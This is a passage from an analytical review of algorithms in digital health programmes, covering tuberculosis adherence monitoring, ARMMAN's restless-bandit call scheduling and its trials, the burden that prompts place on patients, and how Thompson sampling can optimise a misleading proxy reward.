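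Killian, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data*, studied the records of nearly 17,000 people in Mumbai. Almost 15% of those with a known outcome had called on fewer than a quarter of days, yet had been cured or had completed treatment. The 99DOTS dashboard marks a patient for high attention after four missed calls in seven days, so these people took up health workers' time throughout their treatment. Many of them could be identified early by checking whether a health worker had entered doses by hand in the first week. Patients with such entries were likely to go on taking pills without calling, and this check worked almost as well as machine learning. Patients who took their pills without calling clustered at certain clinics, which suggests that the clinics partly explain the missing calls. The researchers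 proposed monitoring these patients in another way.

### What a detector gets wrong

Many programme teams would like to detect disengagement automatically. Consider a hypothetical detector that monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have disengaged. It flags 80% of the patients who have disengaged (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
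|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not disengaged | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 flagged patients, 135 (63%) have not disengaged. There are nine times as many engaged patients as disengaged ones, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If only 20 patients had disengaged, as might happen in the first week, the detector would flag 163 people and be wrong about 147 of them. Waiting for a longer silence before flagging anyone would reduce false alarms but delay help for those who needed it. These invented figures also assume a more accurate detector than 99DOTS, where silence detected missed medicine with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 70%.

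The harm depends on how the programme responds to silence. If it sends more insistent prompts, some will reach people in hospital or in mourning, and others may push a heart patient with chest pain to start walking again.

If the programme passes the flag to a clinic, the clinic may label the patient "non-adherent". For example, a man whose phone has broken may be taking every blood pressure tablet, but his blood pressure stays high because the drug does not suit him. A doctor who reads the label may urge him to take his tablets when he needs a different drug, and the label may stay in his notes long after he has replaced the phone. An entry such as "no data for nine days" would be more accurate and would leave the doctor to ask why.

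A programme may instead save money by withdrawing support from people who seem to have left. Some of the 135 would then lose help they were using. They would also have fewer prompts to answer and so show fewer signs of engagement, which would seem to confirm that they had left. Zhao describes a similar loop in the allocation of care, where giving a group less help reduces the observed benefit and so seems to justify giving it even less.

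The 20 missed patients face a different danger, because nobody is looking for them. Their condition may get worse while they tap on each message out of habit, like the tuberculosis patients who called without taking their pills.

The most serious problem would remain even if the detector were perfect. A patient who is silent because she is in hospital has not disengaged, so the detector would correctly not flag her and nobody would call, though she may need help more urgently than anyone it flags. A programme that relies on silence to notice illness needs a separate check for illness, such as a question about symptoms and a clinician who follows up if the patient doesn't answer.

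Even among the 80 patients who were flagged correctly, some will have made a considered decision to leave, which is their right. The purpose of calling them is to confirm that decision and ask whether anything went wrong, not to persuade them to stay.

### Predicting who will lapse

A health worker can tell many of these causes apart in a conversation, but there are too few health workers to speak to everyone. In Mumbai, one worker may look after more than 100 tuberculosis patients. According to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), ARMMAN has about 200,000 women enrolled at any time and enough staff for 1,000 calls a week.

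Programmes could predict who is about to drop out and phone those at highest risk. Killian and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which tuberculosis patients would reach four missed calls in seven days during the coming week. When they set it to catch 80% of these patients in past records, it wrongly flagged 41% of the others, while a simple count of recent missed calls wrongly flagged 63%. But such lapses followed only about 15% of the records, so roughly three in four of the patients the network flagged would not have had one. The network also predicts missed calls, not missed pills, and the urine tests show that patients often take their pills without calling.

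Unrecorded help creates a subtler problem. Suppose a patient misses a week of doses, a health worker visits him at home, and he starts taking his pills again, but the visit is not in the data. A network trained on records like this learns that a bad week is followed by a good one, and predicts that the next patient like him will recover without help. If the clinic follows the prediction, it cancels the visits that were producing the recoveries.

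Killian and colleagues reduced this risk by training the network only to predict when a patient would first cross the dashboard's threshold for high attention. Health workers had said they reserved home visits for patients who seemed non-adherent, so a visit was unlikely before that point. This solution works only if staff use the dashboard in this way.

### How a restless bandit allocates calls

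Another weakness of ranking by risk is that the people most likely to drop out may not be those whom a call would help. ARMMAN therefore uses a restless bandit, a method that ranks people each week by how much they stand to gain from a call. It is called "restless" because a woman's listening can change even in weeks when nobody calls her.

1. The system gives each woman a state. She is "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and "not engaging" if she did not.
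2. It estimates how likely she is to be engaging next week, with and without a call, from each of the two states. Few women have ever had a call, so the system pools the records of women who behaved alike. It places a newcomer in one of these groups by her age, education, income and other details from enrolment.
3. It calculates how much a call this week would add to her listening over the following weeks.
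4. It lists the women with the most to gain, stopping when the week's calls run out.

An example with three hypothetical women who have all stopped listening shows how this differs from ranking by risk. If any of them starts again, she has a 90% chance each week of continuing into the next.

| | Chance of listening next week without a call | With a call | Extra weeks of listening from one call |
|---|---|---|---|
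| Asha | 10% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Bina | 60% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Chitra | 2% | 5% | 0.25 |

The last column comes from the formula *d* / (1 − *s* + *r*), where *d* is how much a call raises the chance of listening next week, *s* is the chance that a listening woman continues, and *r* is the chance that a silent woman returns by herself. The advantage of a call shrinks each week because some women who return will stop again and some who got no call will come back anyway. Chitra ranks first by risk, but Asha ranks first by gain. Bina ranks last by gain because she will probably return without a call.

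This formula assumes a single call, but a real planner must also consider calling later. Finding the best plan for thousands of women over many weeks is impractical, so ARMMAN's system uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest hypothetical bonus for not calling her this week that would make not calling as good as calling. The larger the bonus, the more useful the call. The system can calculate the index for each woman separately, which makes the method practical for a charity with little computing power.

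### What the calls achieved

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested the method on 23,003 women over seven weeks. They randomly divided the women into three groups. In the first group, health workers called about 225 women a week whom the bandit chose. In the second, they called the same number in order of enrolment. The third group got no extra calls.

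Listening usually declines over time, so the researchers counted how many weeks of listening each group lost compared with its starting level. The group without extra calls lost 1,944 weeks. The bandit group lost 622 fewer, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044), while the group called in order of enrolment lost 101 fewer, or 5% (p = 0.74). Each call therefore gained about 0.4 weeks of listening in the bandit group and less than 0.1 in the enrolment-order group. Mate and colleagues call the difference between these two groups significant, but its p-value of 0.098 misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence that the bandit beat a simple list is weaker than the percentages suggest.

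A later trial with 9,000 women, which Verma and colleagues describe in their 2026 review, compared two methods of training the system. The older method trains it to predict women's behaviour as accurately as possible. The newer one, decision-focused learning, adjusts the predictions so that the call list they produce would have worked well when tested on past records. Over six weeks of calls, the newer method reduced lost listening by 31% compared with no calls, and the older method by 10%. The older method had achieved 32% in 2021, so results can evidently vary a lot between groups of women.

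ARMMAN has used the system, SAHELI, since April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. Verma and colleagues' 2023 paper compared 5,000 women in the programme with a similar group who got no live calls. SAHELI prevented about 46% of the decline in listening time over three months, but this amounted to an average of only 12 seconds per woman. A typical message lasts about a minute.

More listening does not necessarily improve health, and *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) acknowledged that ARMMAN had always judged its call scheduling by how much women listened. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether health improved too, in a trial that began with 34,453 women. Months after the calls, interviewers who did not know which group a woman was in asked about her health and her baby's.

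The paper highlights three improvements. After the birth, 30.6% of women who had received a call were still taking calcium, against 24.4% of the comparison group (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). When asked the baby's birth weight, 83.6% gave an answer that was scored as correct, against 76.6% (p = 0.008).

These results are weak evidence that the calls changed behaviour. The researchers report 22 survey questions, of which about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. The results also leave out the last of the trial's three cohorts, which showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute the lack of difference to that cohort's already high level of listening.

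The birth-weight result is especially hard to interpret. Only a weight of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more counted as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a lower weight scored nothing. About 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The question may therefore have measured how heavy the babies were, which one phone call is unlikely to have changed much.

Excluding women who did not answer also biased the comparison. Of the 4,495 women selected for a call, 3,469 picked up, and the researchers included only these in the treated group. They could not apply the same filter to the comparison group, because nobody had called those women. Women who answer a health worker's call are probably easier to reach and more interested in the programme than those who don't, so the treated group may have been more likely to take supplements anyway. The 2024 study had included everyone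 selected, whether or not she answered, which keeps the comparison fair but dilutes any benefit. It found no conclusive effect.

### Whether the hardest to reach miss out

A system that ranks people by expected gain could neglect those who are hardest to help. In the invented example, Chitra might never get a call. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) gives an example in which, without a fairness rule, about half of the people never got any help, while 30% got it more than 50 times. The neglect can also reinforce itself, because someone without help may decline until a call would make little difference, and her low expected gain then keeps her off the list.

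ARMMAN's records partly address this worry. A woman in SAHELI gets at most one call. In the 2023 evaluation, the quarter of women who had listened least beforehand gained the most, at 39 extra seconds each. The calls also favoured disadvantaged women, as ARMMAN had intended. Women with little or no schooling made up 5.5% of those selected for calls, compared with 2.8% of those enrolled. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so nobody can check whether the system favours some castes or religious groups.

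However, these figures cover only women who were eligible for a call. SAHELI leaves out anyone who has not listened to a message for six weeks, because many such numbers are wrong or out of service and some of the women are not pregnant. This is a sensible way to save calls, but it also excludes women who have lost access to their phones. In the 2025 trial, the researchers removed inactive women before the algorithm ranked anyone, which cut the total from 34,453 to 19,970. The 42% they removed therefore included the women who were hardest to reach.

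Researchers have proposed several fairness rules for the ranking. *Efficient Resource Allocation* guarantees each person help at some minimum rate, while *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021) guarantees each person a minimum chance of help. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) also selects people partly at random, so that those with less to gain are still sometimes chosen. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) criticises some earlier proposals for applying one universal rule to people who differ. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) aims for fair outcomes rather than an equal share of calls, which could mean making more calls to those who respond least.

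The shortage of calls limits what any of these rules can do. At 1,000 calls a week, ARMMAN would need almost four years to call each of its 200,000 women once, and a woman stays in the programme for less than two years, so it cannot guarantee everyone a call. ARMMAN could, however, reserve 100 calls a week for women chosen at random. Each woman would have only about a 4% chance of getting one of these calls over 80 weeks, but the calls would show whether the system had underestimated people like Chitra.

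Such a lottery would have to include women who had been silent for more than six weeks, because a fairness rule cannot help anyone the programme has already removed from the list. Many calls to these women would reach dead numbers. It might be cheaper to first have the health workers who enrolled them, often by going door to door, check their numbers and ask whether they still want the messages.

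## How prompts become a burden

Patients who want to stay in a programme can still tire of its prompts. One message is a very small burden, but a system with four decision points a day could send nearly 1,500 a year. Each prompt interrupts the patient with a request, and she may feel bad if she doesn't act on it.

### Four kinds of burden

Interruption is the attention a prompt takes from whatever the patient was doing. Effort is the work of reading the prompt, answering it and doing what it suggests. Guilt is the distress patients feel when they don't do what they were prompted to do. Treatment fatigue is weariness with being a patient. It builds up over months, and patients who tire of the app can also tire of the treatment itself.

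| Burden | In Ruth's week | What a programme can easily record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A buzz on her wrist during a funeral | The number and times of prompts | What she was doing, and how much the buzz disturbed her |
| Effort | A walk up a steep street on a tired day | Steps | How hard the walk felt |
| Guilt | Four unopened prompts on her phone | That she did not open them | How she felt when she saw them |
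| Treatment fatigue | The watch stays in a drawer at weekends | A weaker response to prompts | Whether she is weary or has stopped noticing them |

When people report putting great effort into a health programme, it can be a sign of either commitment or burden. In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, a study of a chatbot that helps people stop smoking, participants reported how much effort they had put into each activity and how likely they would be to return if nobody paid them. The researchers then trained a model to optimise effort over time, treating effort as a sign of commitment. For a heart patient, though, a report of great effort might mean that a walk was too hard. The question about returning unpaid comes closer to measuring burden, because the answer depends on whether participants think the programme is worth the trouble.

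Fatigue is harder to separate from habituation, the weakening of a response to repeated prompts. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, the protocol for a microrandomised trial, describes a common approach. At each mealtime the system picks one of three reminders at random, and the researchers check whether the participant logs a meal within two hours. A change in a reminder's effect over the study would suggest habituation or fatigue but not show which. The fading effect of VALENTINE's texts is ambiguous in the same way. New wording may be what a patient needs if they no longer notice a prompt, but a patient who is bothered by the prompts needs fewer of them.

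### Why students stopped responding

*Understanding Disengagement in Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions* (Park and Lee, 2023) followed 54 students in South Korea who wanted to sit less. For eight weeks, an app sounded an alarm whenever a student had been sitting for 50 minutes. Students who walked 100 steps within ten minutes of an alarm earned about 10 US cents, up to 90 cents a day. The alarms sounded only during a nine-hour window, which each student chose from three options. The students received 12,042 alarms, or about four each per day.

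At first the students responded to 53% of the alarms, but in the second week this fell to 31%. Over the eight weeks, they also went from opening the app 4.2 times a day to 1.5 times. Park and Lee grouped the students by their answers to questionnaires about self-control and proneness to boredom.

| Share of alarms followed by a walk | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 53% | 16% | 22% |
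| High self-control, low boredom (12 students) | 53% | 34% | 63% |
| Middling on both | 52% | 14% | 14% |
| Low self-control, high boredom | 54% | 7% | 7% |

The groups were almost identical in the first week, so a programme could not have told them apart by their early behaviour. The week 8 average also describes nobody well, because one small group had recovered while the others had almost stopped responding.

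Interviews with 30 of the students suggested four main reasons for giving up:

- **Habituation and boredom.** The sound and message never changed, and one student "became numb to the alarms".
- **Bad timing.** An alarm broke another student's concentration during a practice exam. After several such experiences, the student began to ignore the alarms.
- **Distrust.** Nine students said that the app counted steps inconsistently. Another student would miss an alarm while fetching water, then see it on returning and refuse to walk again.
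- **Low rewards.** Some students lost heart when they saw how little money they had earned, although 23 said that the rewards encouraged them.

In the study, unread alarms stayed on the phone, and one student reported being "ashamed when I saw so many messages". Park and Lee treat this guilt as a benefit, classifying it as self-reflection, one of the things that brought people back. It may well have worked for a healthy student who had skipped a two-minute walk, but a patient who had stayed in her chair because her chest hurt might take the same messages as a reproach.

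Adherence was also a poor guide to how burdensome students found the alarms. In the group that recovered, which followed the most alarms, the average score for boredom with the app rose from 19.0 to 25.4 between weeks 2 and 8. In the middling group, which was following only 14% of alarms by week 8, it rose from 18.9 to 22.6. The least responsive group ended up the most bored, at 28.1. A system that judged burden by how often students responded would have missed that the recovered group was more bored than the middling one.

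The study had no group without alarms, so it cannot show how much of the decline the alarms caused. Exams or fading enthusiasm may have contributed. The participants were also young and free of serious illness. Cardiac patients may have stronger reasons to persist, or less energy for it.

### A model of engagement

The students' experience suggests that each prompt can change how the patient responds to the next. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick and colleagues express this idea as an equation for a patient's engagement, by which they mean her capacity to take part:

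next engagement = *a* × present engagement + *b* × prompt sent + *c* × action taken + noise

"Prompt sent" and "action taken" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of today's engagement carries over to tomorrow. The noise stands for everything else that makes one day better than another. When the system sends a prompt, the chance that the patient acts on it is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* + *m*)), where *x* is her engagement and *m* is higher for treatments that are easier to follow. The chance rises with engagement but never quite reaches 0 or 1.

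If *b* is negative, the prompt drains the patient whether or not she acts on it. If *c* is negative, acting on the prompt drains her, as when a walk leaves someone with a weak heart exhausted the next day. If *c* is positive, acting on the prompt makes her more likely to act again, perhaps because she is forming a habit or gaining confidence. A patient can easily have a negative *b* and a positive *c* if she dislikes being told to walk but feels better after walking.

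This example uses invented values: *a* = 0.8, *b* = −0.5, *c* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5. A prompt that the patient ignores lowers her engagement by 0.5, and one that she follows lowers it by 0.3. To keep the sums simple, the calculation omits the noise and replaces the yes-or-no action with the chance of acting, *p*.

With a prompt every day, engagement eventually settles where *x* = 0.8*x* − 0.5 + 0.2*p*, which simplifies to *x* = *p* − 2.5. Only a *p* of about 0.13 satisfies both this equation and the formula for the chance of acting. The same method gives the long-run results for other schedules.

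| Schedule | Engagement when a prompt arrives | Chance of acting on it | Actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | −2.37 | 13% | 0.13 |
| Every second day | −0.94 | 39% | 0.20 |
| Every third day | −0.53 | 49% | 0.16 |
| Every fourth day | −0.34 | 54% | 0.13 |

The best of these schedules uses an intermediate number of prompts. Daily prompts achieve no more than prompts every fourth day, but interrupt patients four times as often.

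A short test would wrongly favour daily prompts. If the patient starts with an engagement of 0, daily prompts produce about 2.9 actions in the first week, compared with 2.1 from alternate-day prompts, which take about four weeks to catch up. An algorithm that considers only today's reward would never find the alternate-day schedule, because the patient has a chance of acting only on days with a prompt.

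The model counts only actions that follow a prompt, so it omits walks that a patient takes on days without one. This may make sparse schedules look worse than they are. The model also doesn't account for patients quitting the programme, which makes frequent schedules look better than they are.

### What the data say about *b* and *c*

Pulick and colleagues estimated these numbers from a trial in which 16 people received prompts at work for up to four weeks. Each hour, the system randomly asked them to stand up, asked them to take a short walk, or sent nothing. The estimates for *b* were mostly negative, and more so for the walk, so the more demanding request seemed to be a greater burden. The estimates for *c* were mostly positive. Both are uncertain because the trial was so small. The researchers did not test whether another equation would fit the data better, and they used hourly data to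 model daily prompts.

A simulation of 100 patients over two years compared ways of choosing prompts. In some settings, simple rules worked well enough for up to about half of the patients, while the others did better with an algorithm that planned ahead. Among the patients whom each method served worst, the planning algorithm's shortfall from the ideal was a third to a half of the next best method's.

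Part of that advantage may come from an option the researchers added, a motivating activity that earned no reward of its own but could raise engagement if the patient did it. They set its *b* to zero, so suggesting it placed no burden on the patient. But both real prompts in the trial appeared to be draining, and a patient tired of messages may be just as tired of encouraging ones.

### Prompts that wear out and recover

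A related approach, the ROGUE bandit (short for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy"), tracks the effectiveness of each kind of prompt separately. A prompt can lose some of its effect each time the system uses it and regain it while the system uses something else. The algorithm estimates how quickly each prompt loses and recovers its effect, and may hold back one that would still work today so that it works better next week.

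*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that chooses partly at random, as a microrandomised trial requires. In tests using data from two such trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, this version came closer to the best possible schedule than existing methods did.

Resting one prompt can help if the patient is tired of that particular message. A patient bored with a text about walking to the end of the street may respond to one about the park while the first text regains its effect. If she is tired of her wrist buzzing, every text adds to the problem, and rotating them only hides it. ROGUE bandits suit the first kind of fatigue, and the single engagement score in Pulick and colleagues' model suits the second. A programme that mistakes the second kind for the first will keep changing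 its messages when the patient wants fewer of them.

The random element also has drawbacks. If the chance of a prompt can never fall below 10%, as in HeartSteps, a patient with four decision points a day would get nearly three prompts a week even after the algorithm had estimated that they did not help her. Random prompts are also harder to plan around than regular ones. One of Park and Lee's students, whose alarms were regular, came to treat them like a school bell and arranged the working day around them.

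### When bad tailoring makes people quit

Researchers cannot try every algorithm on patients, so they often test algorithms on simulated patients first. *StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024) describes a simulator for walking programmes. At each decision point, the algorithm can send nothing, a general message or a message tailored to one of two situations, such as being stressed or not stressed. The algorithm may have to guess the patient's situation from uncertain data.

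The simulated person has a level of habituation and a risk of disengagement, both between 0 and 1. With the default settings, and leaving out random variation, they change as follows:

| What the algorithm does | Habituation | Risk of disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | Falls by a tenth of its level | Stays the same |
| Sends a general or correctly tailored message | Rises by 0.05 | Falls by a tenth of its level |
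| Sends a wrongly tailored message | Rises by 0.05 | Rises by 0.4 |

A suitable message produces fewer extra steps as habituation rises. After 20 messages in a row, habituation reaches 1 and further messages add no steps. If the algorithm alternates messages with silence, habituation settles at about 0.5. When the risk of disengagement passes a set limit, the person quits and all later rewards are zero.

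Under these rules, three wrong guesses in a row raise the risk from zero to its maximum, while it takes seven suitable messages to halve it. When the situation is uncertain, a general message may therefore be better than a personal one that could be wrong. For example, "Well done for resting", sent to someone who has spent the day caring for a sick parent, is worse than a plain suggestion to take a walk.

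The designers assumed these figures rather than measuring them in patients, and one assumption is doubtful. In the simulator, an annoyed person's risk of quitting can fall after another suitable message but never after a period without messages. An algorithm trained there could learn to keep annoyed people from quitting by messaging them again, even when some would prefer a week without messages.

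### The burden penalty in Oralytics

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, uses an algorithm whose reward includes a penalty that discourages prompting. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, the algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. An electric toothbrush then measures the person's brushing. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward as brushing quality minus this penalty. Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180.

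The cost applies only when the algorithm sends a prompt, and it has two parts:

- 100 points if the person has recently averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and has received prompts at more than half of the recent decision points
- 100 points if the person has received prompts at more than 80% of the recent decision points, however well they brush

Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. With 14 decision points a week, the first limit is roughly seven prompts and the second roughly 11. When someone brushes well and their prompts exceed both limits, the penalty is 200.

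The penalty almost rules out prompts for good brushers. Because the score is capped at 180, a prompt can add at most 69 points for someone who already averages 111 seconds, which is less than the 100-point penalty. The algorithm may still send some prompts, since its designers always keep the probability of sending one above zero.

Trella and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by simulation. Having no penalty gave the worst results in every version they tried, but the simulation made this likely because its prompts lost some or all of their effect when a person crossed the same limits that triggered the penalty. The simulation used brushing data from 13 people who had never received a prompt, so the data could not show how many prompts are too many. Experts set the limits. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) confirms that the algorithm kept the two penalties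 of 100.

The penalty also protects future brushing more than it protects people from annoyance. The designers judged each version by total brushing quality, so someone who disliked every prompt but kept brushing just as well would not have affected their choice.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm in the later trial learned that a morning prompt was ineffective for people who brushed fairly well, had opened the app the day before and had received prompts 45% of the time. A sensible burden rule should produce this result. However, the algorithm learned from rewards that already included the penalty, so the result may partly reflect the designers' assumptions about burden.

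### Two ways to misjudge burden

In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) recognise that too many prompts can cause burden, habituation and dropout, while too few reduce the programme's benefit.

Underestimating the burden of prompts drives patients away, and their departure can hide the mistake. The patients who stay are those who tolerate prompts best, so the average response may improve as others leave. If the algorithm learns mainly from those who stay, its estimates will overstate how much patients like frequent prompts.

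A programme that overestimates burden withholds help from people who want it. Suppose the patient in the worked example doesn't mind prompts at all, so her true *b* is 0. Daily prompts would then produce about 0.78 actions a day. If the programme instead uses a *b* of −0.5 and prompts her every second day, she manages only 0.35. The opposite mistake, sending daily prompts to someone whose *b* is −0.5, reduces her actions from 0.20 a day to 0.13. Overestimating loses more actions in this example, though the comparison would change if annoyed patients could quit.

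The two errors also differ in how easily staff can notice them. Patients who get too many prompts may complain or text STOP, but a patient who gets too few seldom knows that the system withheld any. This second error can also occur when a patient stops replying because her phone is broken, and the programme treats her silence as irritation and cuts back the prompts she was relying on.

Oralytics learned a single rule for all its participants, because 70 days gave too little data to learn one for each person. The rule used recent toothbrushing, recent prompts, time of day and app use, but not how much each person minded being prompted. Two people with the same recent record would therefore have the same chance of being prompted, even if one found the prompts helpful and the other was close to deleting the app.

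### Asking the patient instead

Patients know things about the burden of prompts that no sensor records. They could tell the programme how they feel or set a limit, such as three prompts a week and none on Sundays.

*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) proposes that patients describe their state in their own words, for instance each morning. A learning algorithm suggests a prompt, and a language model can block that prompt after reading the patient's description. This would spare someone with flu or a sprained ankle from a suggestion to walk. The method did better than the learning algorithm alone when people were sometimes unable to walk, but only in simulation, using patient descriptions that were also written by a language model.

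Those descriptions included "I'm feeling dizzy" and "I'm out of breath". Blocking the prompt is the right response to "I can't find my shoes", but a heart patient who reports breathlessness may need a clinician. A programme that invites such messages has to make sure someone acts on them.

Asking patients questions also burdens them. Karine and Marlin accept that continuous questions would be too much and suggest one a day, with the option of adding more when something changes. Even one a day amounts to 365 a year. Pulick and colleagues' algorithm requires a daily measure of the patient's engagement, which they expect to get from daily check-ins with no missing answers. Their equation includes the burden of a prompt but not that of the check-in question. The patients with the lowest engagement are the least likely to reply, so answers would be missing when the algorithm most needed them.

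A limit takes much less of the patient's time, because she sets it once. Lee and Park (2025), in *Understanding Disengagement in AI-based Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions*, recommend giving people more control over when alarms sound. The students in their study had already chosen a nine-hour window, and alarms still interrupted their work, so a broad preference does not prevent bad timing. A limit can also go out of date. Ruth chose four prompts a day when she enrolled, probably at her most determined, and by winter she may want two or none.

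None of these studies compared limits that patients chose with limits that an algorithm inferred. Still, it is better for the patient to set the limit, because the programme then does not have to guess why she isn't responding. The algorithm can choose when to send prompts within that limit. Each prompt could include a small link for raising or lowering the limit, which would take almost no effort to ignore. The limit should cover the programme's questions as well as its prompts.

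## How the algorithm chooses a prompt, and how it can learn the wrong lesson

Within any limit the patient sets, the algorithm chooses which prompt to send and when. Many programmes use Thompson sampling, which Russo, Van Roy and colleagues trace to a 1933 proposal for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials (*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, 2017). Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues call it the most common approach in trials of digital programmes (*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, 2025). Because it chooses partly at random, researchers can work out afterwards whether the prompts helped. But it optimises for whatever reward its designers pick, even one that has little to do with health.

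### Thompson sampling with two messages

Suppose that a programme for people with high blood pressure can send a man one of two messages when he reaches a supermarket. The gentle one suggests a low-salt soup, and the alarming one warns that salt could give him a stroke. The reward is 1 if he opens the message and 0 if he doesn't. So far he has opened one of five gentle messages and two of four alarming ones. The algorithm then goes through four steps:

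1. **Beliefs.** For each message, it works out a range of plausible opening rates from two counts, the opens plus one and the non-opens plus one. (The added ones reflect a starting point at which every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely.) The gentle message has counts of 2 and 5, which give an average rate of 2/7, or 29%. The alarming one has counts of 3 and 3, which give 50%. Both ranges are wide after so few messages.
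2. **Draw.** It draws one rate at random from each range, with likelier rates coming up more often. Say it draws 41% for the gentle message and 33% for the alarming one.
3. **Choice.** It sends the message with the higher draw. This time that is the gentle one, even though its average is lower.
4. **Update.** The man does not open the message, so the gentle counts become 2 and 6 and the average falls to 25%. The alarming counts stay the same.

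At his next visit the draws are 22% and 58%, so the algorithm sends the alarming message. He opens it, and the message's average rises to 57%.

| | Gentle messages opened | Alarming messages opened | Chance that the next message is gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 20% |
| After the first visit | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 15% |
| After the second visit | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 9% |

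Each range is a beta distribution. With counts α and β, the probability density of an opening rate θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and the distribution's average is α/(α+β).

A simpler, greedy algorithm would always send the message with the higher average, and could keep sending a poor one that was lucky early on. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options that have succeeded 600 times in 1,000, 400 times in 1,000 and twice in five. A greedy algorithm always picks the first. Thompson sampling picks the first 82% of the time and the third 18% of the time, because five attempts are too few to rule it out. It almost never picks the second, which is very unlikely to be the best.

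A contextual bandit fits a statistical model of how a prompt's effect varies with the patient's situation, instead of keeping two counts per message. It still draws, chooses and updates by the same logic.

### When the reward is opening the message

Suppose 20% of patients open the gentle message and 10% act on it by buying less salty food, while 40% open the alarming message and 8% act on it.

| For every 1,000 messages | Gentle | Alarming |
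|---|---|---|
| Patients open it | 200 | 400 |
| Patients open it and buy less salty food | 100 | 80 |
| Patients open it and change nothing | 100 | 320 |

An algorithm that is rewarded for each open will eventually send the alarming message almost every time. For every 1,000 messages, the programme gains 200 opens and loses 20 healthier purchases, and 320 people read a warning about strokes without changing what they buy. More data would not correct this, because the alarming message does get more opens. Staff who judged the programme by its opening rate would think it had improved.

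Rewarding the algorithm for purchases would correct this, but it would learn far more slowly, even if it had data on what people bought. A proxy like opening is attractive partly because it gives a quicker answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in opens, a programme would need to send each message about 80 times. For the same chance of detecting the difference in purchases, it would need to send each about 3,200 times, which would take more than 17 years of daily messages to one patient.

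Researchers do use rewards of this kind. *BFTS* (2026) compares learning algorithms on data from a trial of Drink Less, an app for adults at risk of hazardous drinking. The trial aimed to find the notification wording that got the most people to engage with the app, and the reward was whether someone opened the app between 8 and 9 pm. Opening the app may well help people drink less, but an algorithm with this reward would also favour a frightening message if it got more people to open the app.

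The myBPmyLife trial shows that prompts can increase app use without increasing the behaviour they encourage. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) analysed 287 people with high blood pressure who received about one randomly timed prompt a day for six months, half about activity and half about diet. In the hour after a dietary prompt, people were about twice as likely to use the app and made about twice as many searches for low-salt food. Yet over the next 24 hours they recorded no more low-salt choices than at other times (0.93 times as many, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.04).

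This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers decided after the trial to examine app use, and people may have chosen low-salt food without recording it. But any choices they did record went through the same app, so extra app use should, if anything, have led to more records. A bandit algorithm rewarded for app use would have rated these prompts as very successful.

### LowSalt4Life 2

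LowSalt4Life 2, a trial at the University of Michigan, tested an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. It used app opening as its reward, and its designers explained in unusual detail why they chose that reward and when they expected it to fail. One group got the app alone and the other also got prompts (Gonzalez and colleagues). Each group had 200 patients (James, Krein and colleagues, 2026, *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*).

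Americans get most of their salt from processed food and restaurant meals, so the decision points were arrivals at grocery shops and restaurants, which the phone detected by GPS. For the first two months, each arrival brought an 80% chance of a prompt. The researchers then randomly moved half of the prompted group to a personalised version, in which a Thompson sampling algorithm set the chance of a prompt from the time of day, the type of day, the weather, what the phone inferred the patient was doing, and whether the patient had opened the app in the past week.

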